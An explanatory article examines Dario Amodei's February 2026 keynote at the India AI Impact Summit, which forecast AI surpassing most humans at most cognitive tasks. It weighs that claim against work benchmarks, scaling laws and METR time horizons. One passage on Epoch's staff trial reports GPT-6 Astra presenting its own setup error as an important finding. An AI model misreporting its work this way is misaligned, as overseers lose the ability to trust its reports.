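# Dario Amodei's forecast at the India AI Impact Summit that AI will soon surpass most humans

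## The speech in New Delhi and its setting

On February 19, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that AI models were "a small number of years" from surpassing most humans at most cognitive tasks. He made the forecast in his prepared keynote, which lasted a little over five minutes. Later that morning, in a public conversation with the Indian technologist Nandan Nilekani, he wondered whether India's economy could grow by 20 or 25 percent a year. Amodei expects AI's economic effects to take longer than the advances in capability he forecast in the keynote.

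### Amodei, Anthropic and the technology

Amodei was 43 when he gave the speech. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Princeton on the collective behavior of neural circuits, then worked on machine learning at Baidu, Google and OpenAI. He left OpenAI with a group that included his sister Daniela, and they founded Anthropic in 2021 (O'Brien, 2026, *How Modi’s AI handholding moment backfired*). They promised a clearer focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence, the better-than-human AI that both companies want to build. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Anthropic released the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2023. Anthropic makes its money mainly by selling Claude to businesses.

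Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. The calculation uses a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than rules written by hand. During training, a computer runs the program over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Further rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as computer code that runs correctly.

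Compute means the amount of calculation all this takes and, in practice, the chips and electricity needed to do it. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the scientific report that an international panel published shortly before the summit. A person doing one sum a second would need about three billion billion years to do that many. According to the same summary, the compute that developers use has grown exponentially since 2012, and better algorithms and better data have also contributed to recent progress.

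An AI agent works toward a goal in a series of steps, with little or no human direction between them, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. If asked to find out why a piece of software crashes and to repair it, an agent picks a first step, carries it out with a software tool (opening a file, running a program, searching the web), reads the result and picks the next step. Anthropic gave processing claims and handling compliance reviews as examples of such work when it announced a partnership with the Indian technology company Infosys that week. Amodei's forecast is about agents, so a system that could only converse well would not meet his description.

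### The summit

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series of international AI summits, after Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025). India was the first host from the Global South, the term speakers at the summit used for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count about 600,000 visitors, 22 heads of state or government and delegations from more than 100 countries.

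The focus of the summit series had changed by the time it reached New Delhi. At Bletchley Park, governments discussed whether the most capable models might threaten human existence, and they agreed that states should test such models before release. In New Delhi, the organizers wanted to discuss what AI could do for farmers, patients and schoolchildren, and how to get it to them. Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in the four closing declarations. They found fifteen in the Bletchley text, fourteen in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's, whose drafters wrote of "secure and trusted" AI instead. Counting words is a crude measure, and the summit did have a working group on safe and trusted AI, which proposed a shared repository of methods for testing models. But some attendees noticed the same change. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which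 campaigns on AI risks, complained to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that people had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors but none of this had reached the official outcome.

The summit ran from February 16 to 20, though some published sources give a start date of February 14 or an end date of February 21. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit Receives Phenomenal Global Response*, a government notice from before the event, gives the correct dates, and Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026) reported on February 20 that the summit had concluded that day after five days. The later end date comes from the accompanying trade exhibition, which the government kept open for one more day. The state broadcaster reported this correctly in News On AIR's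 *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21* (2026), but India TV's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 extended* (2026) applied the extension to the whole summit. The closing declaration probably added to the confusion, because many expected it on Friday and it came out late on Saturday the 21st. The February 14 start date, given in Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), doesn't match the government's notices.

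Amodei spoke on the Thursday, the day for national leaders, when the organizers closed the exhibition to the public. Many people remember the day for a photograph. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called thirteen technology executives onto the stage and had them join hands and raise them. Amodei stood next to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and his former colleague. The two avoided each other's hands for several seconds, then each raised a fist. Altman later said he had been confused about what to do, and Anthropic declined to comment. In an interview that appeared in June 2026, with a transcript in The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'*, Amodei said the summit was "extremely disorganised" and blamed the scene on that and a last-minute change in the order in which people stood. He added that he meant nothing against India in particular, since all summits with heads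 of state were like that. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) describes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio running late in gridlocked traffic.

### What Anthropic was selling in India

Amodei's company, Anthropic, opened an office in Bengaluru the week of the summit. It was the company's second in Asia, after Tokyo, and was led by Irina Ghose, its new managing director for India. In its announcement, Anthropic called India the second-largest market for Claude.ai, its website and app for using Claude directly. Nearly half of Indian use was for computer and mathematical tasks, mostly building and modernizing software. Anthropic's run-rate revenue in India (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had doubled since October 2025, when it first announced its expansion there. It published no rupee or dollar figure, so there is little indication of how large that revenue was.

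Anthropic's customers already included Air India, whose developers were using the programming agent Claude Code, and the services company Cognizant, which was giving Claude to 350,000 employees around the world. Infosys was the most prominent new partner. The two companies planned to build agents for telecommunications, banking, manufacturing and software development, beginning with industries where regulators demand precision and a record of what was done. In the announcement, Amodei said there was a big gap between a model that works in a demonstration and one that works in a regulated industry, and that Infosys had the industry knowledge needed to close it. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced a similar deal, under which Tata Consultancy Services would give Claude to 50,000 of its staff and build products on it.

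Anthropic was also involved in charitable work. Pratham, a large education nonprofit, was trying out a Claude-based practice-exam tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools. The EkStep Foundation, which builds digital infrastructure, was working with Anthropic on advice for farmers. Anthropic, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project were preparing tests of how well Claude handles Indian languages on practical tasks in fields like farming and law. Anthropic acknowledged that models still do better in English than in any of these languages, and it had spent six months gathering better training data for ten of them.

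Amodei was also in India to sell AI agents, which he forecast would soon outdo most people. The forecast predates the visit, since its central phrase comes from one of his earlier essays. Still, a listener at Infosys or Air India had reason to hear it partly as a description of a future product.

### The keynote

Digital Watch's machine-made transcript, *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), lists the speech as 769 words in 314 seconds. The software misspelled several names, writing "Extep" for EkStep and "CLODS" for Claude's. A second transcript, of the broadcast in CNBC-TV18's *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026), also has misspellings, but its wording of the forecast is identical apart from a stutter, so there is little doubt about what Amodei said.

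Amodei began by thanking Modi and praising the energy of the Indian developers and companies he had met over the previous few days. He recalled the AI summit at Bletchley Park and said that the technical advances in the two and a half years since had been staggering and that the social and ethical questions had become more urgent.

Then came the forecast. In his view AI had been "on an exponential" for the last ten years. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so that each step is larger than the one before it. He called this a sort of "Moore's law for intelligence", after the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, and he said that we were now well advanced on the curve. There were, he went on, "only a small number of years for AI models surpassing the cognitive capabilities", as he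 put it, "of most humans for most things". The grammar is loose, as it often is in speech, but both uses of "most" are deliberate enough, because he repeated them in the next sentence. There he said that we were increasingly close to what he has called "a country of geniuses in a data center", and explained the phrase as a group of AI agents that outdo "most humans at most things" and work together faster than any human team could. (In his essays the same image goes with a higher bar, AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.)

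The forecast takes up three sentences and fewer than a hundred words. Amodei cited no measurement, named no year, and did not say what was growing exponentially or why the growth should continue. Listeners who heard only the keynote had to take his word for it, though a five-minute address to heads of government is no place for a technical argument, and he has made the case at length elsewhere.

He next described the benefits of such a capability, naming cures for diseases that have been incurable for thousands of years, a radical improvement in human health, and an escape from poverty for billions of people, including those in the Global South. In a single sentence on the risks, he said he was concerned about the autonomous behavior of AI models, which might act in ways nobody intended; their misuse by individuals and governments; and economic displacement, in which people lose work or income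 because AI does what they were paid to do.

About half of the speech was about India, which Amodei said had a central role in both AI's benefits and its risks. He said that technology and practices that began in India had often set a standard for the rest of the Global South, and he hoped Anthropic's work with Indian nonprofits would spread in the same way. On the risks, he noted that India was the world's largest democracy and asked to work with it on testing models for safety and security, in the tradition of the government institutes that several countries had set up after the Bletchley Park summit. This request was slightly dated at a summit whose declaration would leave out the word "safety". He saw an even stronger opportunity in studying AI's effects on jobs, and said that Anthropic would join the Indian government's voluntary commitments for AI companies and share its own statistics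 with officials. He closed by saying that AI would greatly grow the economy, but that the speed of the change might lead to "a time of disruption", which companies and governments would have to manage together.

The growth figures come from the fireside conversation, not from this text. The program listed that conversation for 11:15, an hour and a quarter after the keynote, and Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) has the transcript. Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, interviewed Amodei and Nilekani. Nilekani designed Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and is co-founder and chairman of Infosys, which had just become a business partner of Anthropic. Near the end, Amodei raised 20 or 25 percent as a figure he wondered about, though it sounded absurd even to him. He spoke a third time that day, at a round table of executives with Modi. According to the transcript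 in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*, he discussed only partnerships and tracking the economic effects of AI there, and did not repeat the forecast.

News outlets reported the central sentence with varying accuracy. NDTV corrected the grammar by changing "surpassing" to "to surpass" and kept the meaning. The headline of Business Today's *AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence In ‘Few Years’* (2026) omitted both uses of "most". This changes the claim substantially, since a system could be better than most people at most things and still be worse than a competent specialist at every one of them. An entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), departed further from the speech. Its summary, which the site labels as AI-generated, attributes to Amodei an estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophic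 harm, but the keynote contains no such estimate. Amodei did use the word "superhuman", which appears in the entry's title, but only for the speed at which agents could coordinate.

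## What it would mean to surpass most humans at most things

Amodei's forecast had arguably come true before he gave the speech if it is read generously, but on a strict reading it would take a machine that nobody has yet built.

### The wording

"Cognitive capabilities" restricts the claim to mental work, so a model's inability to lay bricks or turn a patient in bed doesn't count against it. The border is blurry, since surgery is both mental and manual, but Amodei has drawn it fairly clearly elsewhere. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes an AI that has no body but can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It could also operate a robot through a computer.

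General-purpose models have begun to control simulated robots too. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure of 64.9 percent for its own Claude Fable 5.2 in a different simulation, in which a model steers two robot arms. These results matter for factories, but the forecast doesn't depend on them, because a model could fail at both simulations and still surpass most people at mental work.

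"Most humans" means more than half of some group, and Amodei didn't say which group. If he meant all adults, the model has to do a task better than the median adult, which is often easy. Most adults can't write a computer program at all, so a model that writes even a clumsy one surpasses them. If he meant the people who do the task for a living, the model has to write better programs than the median professional programmer.

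"Most things" is harder still to define, because there is no natural way to count tasks. Arithmetic can count as one task or fifty. Someone could make the forecast look right by splitting the work that models do well into many separate skills, or make it look wrong by splitting the work they do badly.

Three readings cover most of what a listener might have taken from the sentence:

1. The median-adult reading: AI does better than the median adult on most mental tasks.
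2. The practitioner reading: AI does better than the median practitioner at most of the mental work that people are paid for.
3. The best-expert reading: AI does better than the best experts at nearly everything.

The keynote's literal wording best fits the median-adult reading, but the practitioner reading makes better sense of the speech as a whole. Amodei went on to warn about economic displacement, and a model that could outperform only laypeople would displace hardly anyone, since employers don't hire laypeople to write software or audit accounts.

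The best-expert reading goes beyond anything Amodei said in New Delhi, but not beyond what he had written a month earlier. In his January essay, he argued that if the exponential continued, it could not be more than a few years before AI was "better than humans at essentially everything". The keynote's claim is weaker because it covers only "most humans" and "most things", but it is also less guarded because it omits the essay's condition, which he called uncertain. Both give about the same timeframe, "a few years" in the essay and "a small number of years" in the speech. This is odd, because if AI will be better than everyone at essentially everything within a few years, it should surpass most people at most things a good deal sooner.

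### An invented example

Whether a model surpasses "most humans at most things" can depend on how the phrase is read, as the made-up numbers in the table below illustrate. A percentile of 90 means that the model does better than 90 percent of the group. The last two columns give the hours that two imaginary employees, a programmer and an office manager, spend on each task in a 40-hour week.

| Task | Percentile among all adults | Percentile among practitioners | Programmer's hours | Office manager's hours |
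|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 99 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 99 | 95 | 4 | 4 |
| Writing letters | 90 | 45 | 4 | 10 |
| Running a month-long project | 40 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Learning a new office's habits | 30 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The model does better than the median adult on three of the five tasks (code, mathematics and letters), so the median-adult reading is true of it. It does better than the median practitioner on only two, because the typical person who writes letters for a living is slightly better at it, so the practitioner reading is false. The best-expert reading is also false, since 5% of practitioners are still ahead of the model even in mathematics.

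Weighting the tasks by working hours changes the results. The programmer spends 24 hours of the 40-hour week, or 60 percent, on code and mathematics, where the model beats most practitioners, so the practitioner reading becomes true. The office manager spends only 4 hours, or 10 percent, on such tasks. Even the median-adult reading fails for this job, because the tasks on which the model beats the median adult fill just 14 of the 40 hours. The model is the same in every case, so the results differ only because of the choice of people and weights.

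Two well-informed people, such as a programmer and an office manager, can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it has surpassed most humans at most things.

### Published definitions of general AI

Several groups have tried to make the idea precise by defining artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is close to the practitioner reading, but it weights work by economic value instead of hours.

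In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating general AI by its performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The practitioner reading corresponds roughly to "competent" and the best-expert reading to "superhuman", so Amodei's speech and his essay are about three levels apart.

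*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on a standard psychological theory to divide human mental abilities into ten parts worth ten points each, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, and storing long-term memories. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored 57 out of 100. Its scores varied widely across the parts, and it got zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers chose the equal weights rather than deriving them from evidence. Under their definition, a model with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories would score 90 and would not qualify as AGI.

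In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that some people think general AI has basically arrived already and that only slow adoption hides it. Amodei said he didn't believe that.

### How AI compares with people at work

OpenAI built the test that comes closest to the practitioner reading. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, chosen for their high total pay and because they consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product. An average task takes an expert about seven hours.

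For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Later models passed 50 percent, and the best reached roughly 74 percent in updated results.

That result strongly supports the practitioner reading, perhaps more strongly than it first appears, because the models probably competed with people who were better than the median of their occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues vetted these professionals by video interview and required a record of promotion and recognition. But judging such work is partly a matter of taste, and two human graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. A more serious limit is that each request contains everything the worker needs to know, and the model gets one attempt. The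 team left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. When they gave the models less context, performance fell.

The Remote Labor Index, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on larger jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Human evaluators then decide whether a paying client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's.

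*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, thirteen months after the first results, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, which is around 99 projects completed to a professional standard. Hinchcliffe puts two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about half that score.

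In one failed project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked good at first, but evaluators who examined it closely found crude, rounded prongs. Another client asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was a shapeless mass. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which overestimated the two newest models it graded by a factor of two to three, partly because it couldn't operate the design software well enough to catch such flaws.

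It is hard to predict which projects a model can complete. Models still could not transcribe music in July, though a skilled person can do it quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Their success rate did not fall as the time a person would need rose. This complicates the use of time horizons, which rate a model by the length of task it can complete, for work much beyond programming. Freelance work also leans toward projects with images and sound, where models have been weak, so a set of 240 bookkeeping jobs might well have given a higher figure.

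Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested how well models would do as members of its own staff rather than as freelancers. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models jobs that the group does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best and met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but the staff would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a colleague had handed it in.

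GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models and set the length limit on their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about what those models could do, where a competent researcher would have seen a mistake in the setup. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and again found that none met the employee standard.

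One small research group is a narrow sample, and its method makes progress look slower than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they drop each task once models have mastered it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models can't yet do. It would also help to know how often a human colleague's first draft is accepted unchanged.

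The same gap affects FrontierCode 2.0, the best-known measure of practical programming, in which the coding company Cognition grades AI-written software changes by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest figure in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But maintainers also reject many changes from human programmers, and without the human acceptance rate on the same tasks, one can't place the model above or below the median.

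Scores on professional tests can differ widely for this reason. The best model on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gets 75.5 percent on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. When Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, with hard tasks in eleven fields that include finance and law, the best model got 12 percent. The gap is so large because the designers picked tasks of different difficulty. They also disagree about which tasks count, which is the weighting problem from the invented example. Kan and colleagues left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from elsewhere, whereas OpenAI's team chose its sectors by their share of the economy.

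Nearly all office work now requires operating a computer, and a test called OSWorld measures how well models do it. A model looks at a screen, then clicks and types its way through tasks in ordinary programs. OSWorld's designers had measured people at about 72 percent. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel he recalled models scoring perhaps 15 percent when Anthropic first released the computer-use feature, and 65 to 70 percent about fifteen months later. Models were therefore almost level with people on short computer tasks by February 2026. As late as July, however, the Center for AI Safety still considered operating professional software one of the agents' weakest skills.

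AI is now much better at persuasion than the typical practitioner. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Unlike code or mathematics, a persuasive conversation has no answer that a computer can check, so the result is evidence that models can surpass people even at tasks that can't be marked automatically.

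By December 2026, the median-adult reading had come true, at least for mental tasks that someone can set and mark at a computer. A model that performs about as well as professionals with 14 years' experience is far ahead of the median adult at the same work. The practitioner reading had not come true on balance. It was true of well-specified pieces of work that take about a day, but not yet of work inside an organization or of whole freelance projects, where the best model succeeded on fewer than half. In some fields, above all programming, it was close enough that one more generation of models could change the answer. The best-expert reading remained false. It requires AI to be better than humans at essentially everything, and solving famous mathematical problems, as AI did in 2026, falls far short of that.

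### Learning on the job

All the work tests above measure performance on single tasks. They don't measure whether the worker would do better on the next one, though much of an employee's value comes from improving over months on the job.

Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on this with the example of his own video editors. Over many months, an editor learns what the audience likes, what Patel likes, and which trade-offs between the two he will accept. Patel had spent years building small AI tools for his podcast. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he can't coach it to improve as he would a new employee. So he still hires people, even for text-only tasks.

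Models have difficulty retaining what they learn on a task because the numbers inside them normally stay fixed after training, however many people use them. Whatever a model picks up during a task comes from its context, the text it is processing at the time, and is lost when the task ends unless somebody saves notes and supplies them again.

Amodei replied that this may be enough. Broad training already gives a model more knowledge than any newcomer brings to a job, including, he said, more than he has about samurai, baseball and electronics. The context can supply the rest. A million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) would take a person days or weeks to read, and models learn from examples in the context. He pointed to programming, where a new employee might take six months to learn a company's code and a model simply reads it. He said unfamiliarity with the company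 was not high on the list of complaints about Anthropic's programming agent.

Patel thought that programming was a special case because the code records nearly everything a programmer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record. An editor's sense of what an audience will sit through, for example, isn't written down. He added that the amount of text a model can take in had grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023 and much more slowly since, and that people report worse results when the text gets very long. Amodei regarded both the slowdown and the worse results as engineering problems. Longer contexts need more memory on the chips, and quality suffers when a company trains a model on short texts and then lets customers use it on long ones.

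He told Patel that training and context together "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, and that if not, they would cover a large fraction of it. Anthropic was also working on models that keep learning from experience, and he thought it had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two. In the meantime, he expected a capable agent to learn an editor's job by looking up old episodes, reading what viewers wrote about them, studying past edits and asking the staff questions.

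Others can test that last suggestion, and Epoch's graphics task comes close to doing so. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of their house style and asked for a graphic to match. The context contained the whole style, as Amodei's argument requires, but the model still crammed in so much information that the graph was hard to read. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. This is only one graphic, from a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but picking up patterns from examples was among the things the models in Epoch's trial generally did worst. On this evidence, Patel has the stronger argument for now, at least outside programming.

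## The claim of a Moore's law for intelligence

Amodei's only support for the forecast in his keynote was a "Moore's law for intelligence". The compute that companies put into their models follows such a law. Whether the models' abilities also follow one depends on how they are measured. The best evidence that they do comes from software tasks that a computer can mark.

### What to count instead of transistors

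Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his estimate to a doubling every two years. The revised estimate has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip of 2024 has about 104 billion. That is 25.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every 25 months.

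Anyone can check Moore's law by counting transistors, but intelligence has no agreed unit. A model that gets 80 percent on a test is not twice as intelligent as one that gets 40 percent, and nobody has explained what "twice as intelligent" would mean. A Moore's law for intelligence therefore has to use some other quantity, and there are five reasonable candidates.

| Quantity | Pace of change | Recent figure |
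|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | Grows 4 to 5 times a year | More than 10^26 operations (2025) |
| Price of a fixed test score | Falls about 13-fold a year | 0.04 cents a question for 75 percent on a PhD-level science test (2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises about 15 points a year | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Error in predicting text | Falls about 7 percent a year from added compute alone | Developers seldom publish it |
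| Time horizon on software tasks | Doubles every 3.6 to 7 months | About one working week (November 2026) |

Training compute is the closest match. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI, in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), traced its growth back to 2010, at a rate that implies doubling every five to six months. No other candidate has such a steady record over the full decade Amodei mentioned. But compute is an input to a model, so it is a poor measure of the intelligence that results.

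The price of achieving a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), though the rate varies widely between tests. The price of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, or more than 80-fold a year. These figures matter to anyone who wants to run many copies of a model, but they measure only how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper. Prices could keep falling for some time after the best models stop improving.

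Epoch AI's capability index is a more direct attempt to measure ability. It combines dozens of tests because weak models get almost nothing right on hard tests and strong models get almost everything right on easy ones, so no single test can compare them all. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale by finding the values that best fit the actual scores. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

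Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra also leads on an index built only from mathematics tests, with 170, but Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra on the software version, 167 to 164.

Epoch reported in December 2025 that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the company's progress on the index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

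Even so, a steady gain of 15 points a year is linear growth. The scale works like chess ratings, in which a 200-point gap means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale, but a player rated 2400 is not twice as good as one rated 1200. Doubling has no meaning on such a scale, so the index can show progress speeding up but not that intelligence grows exponentially.

### Scaling laws

Amodei's argument depends on a link between compute and ability. In his January essay, he wrote that he and his co-founders were among the first to document one, the "scaling laws". He co-wrote the best-known paper on them, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author, Jared Kaplan, later co-founded Anthropic with him.

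Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text. If a model gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten, the loss for that token is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. If it gave it one in five, the loss is 1.61. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss L fell in a regular way as the compute C increased:

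L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the loss falls by about 7 percent a year and takes about nine years to halve.

The exponent of 0.05 is out of date. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The paper also added a floor to the formula because no model can predict text perfectly, so only the loss above that floor can shrink.

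A small fall in average loss can accompany a large gain in skill. Most tokens are easy to predict, so much of the later improvement comes from hard ones, such as the last line of a calculation, which a model can predict reliably only if it can do the calculation. But skill also tends to rise slowly with compute. On many tests, the score rises by roughly the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute until it nears full marks, a pattern researchers call log-linear. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, going from 50 to 60 takes ten times the original compute, and reaching 70 takes a hundred times. A company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year therefore gets steady gains.

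The essay says that AI gets "predictably better" at essentially every measurable mental skill as it is given more compute and more training tasks. The scaling laws support that quite well. But predictable improvement isn't necessarily exponential, and the keynote's phrase about Moore's law blurs the distinction.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei has held much the same view of what drives AI progress since about 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he explained it to Patel, clever new methods matter very little and seven basic things matter a lot. The first is the amount of raw compute, the second and third are the amount of data and its quality and variety, and the fourth is how long training lasts. The fifth is an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting the next token or reaching a set goal. The last two, normalization and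 conditioning, keep the numbers inside the model stable during training.

In 2017 the hypothesis was an unproven prediction about AI in general, including robots and game-playing programs, and it has held up well since. The computer scientist Richard Sutton published a similar argument, *The Bitter Lesson*, in 2019, and the models that followed were mostly larger versions of an existing design.

Since about 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that reward good answers. Patel pointed out that this had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei answered that it was "just the same". He said that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose log-linearly with training time, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

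In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found that as training compute increases, success rates follow an S-shaped curve and level off at a ceiling that depends on the training method. Success rates must level off eventually because they can't exceed 100 percent. But if the training method determines the ceiling, clever techniques matter more than the hypothesis allows.

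Patel also raised an objection that he loosely attributed to Sutton. Companies spend enormous sums building practice environments in which models learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need them, so the industry may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that the aim isn't to teach each skill separately. OpenAI's first GPT model trained on a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. He expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

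Amodei conceded it is puzzling that models need trillions of words, far more than any person hears or reads. He guessed that this probably doesn't matter, because a model starts from random numbers while a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved. Training would then correspond partly to evolution and partly to learning. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the next thousandfold increase in compute will work as well as the last.

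### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the one measure of ability that has grown exponentially in a unit people can understand. *Claude needs a day* would be the wrong way to read it, since the unit is the time a human expert needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more.
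2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
3. It gives the AI model software tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

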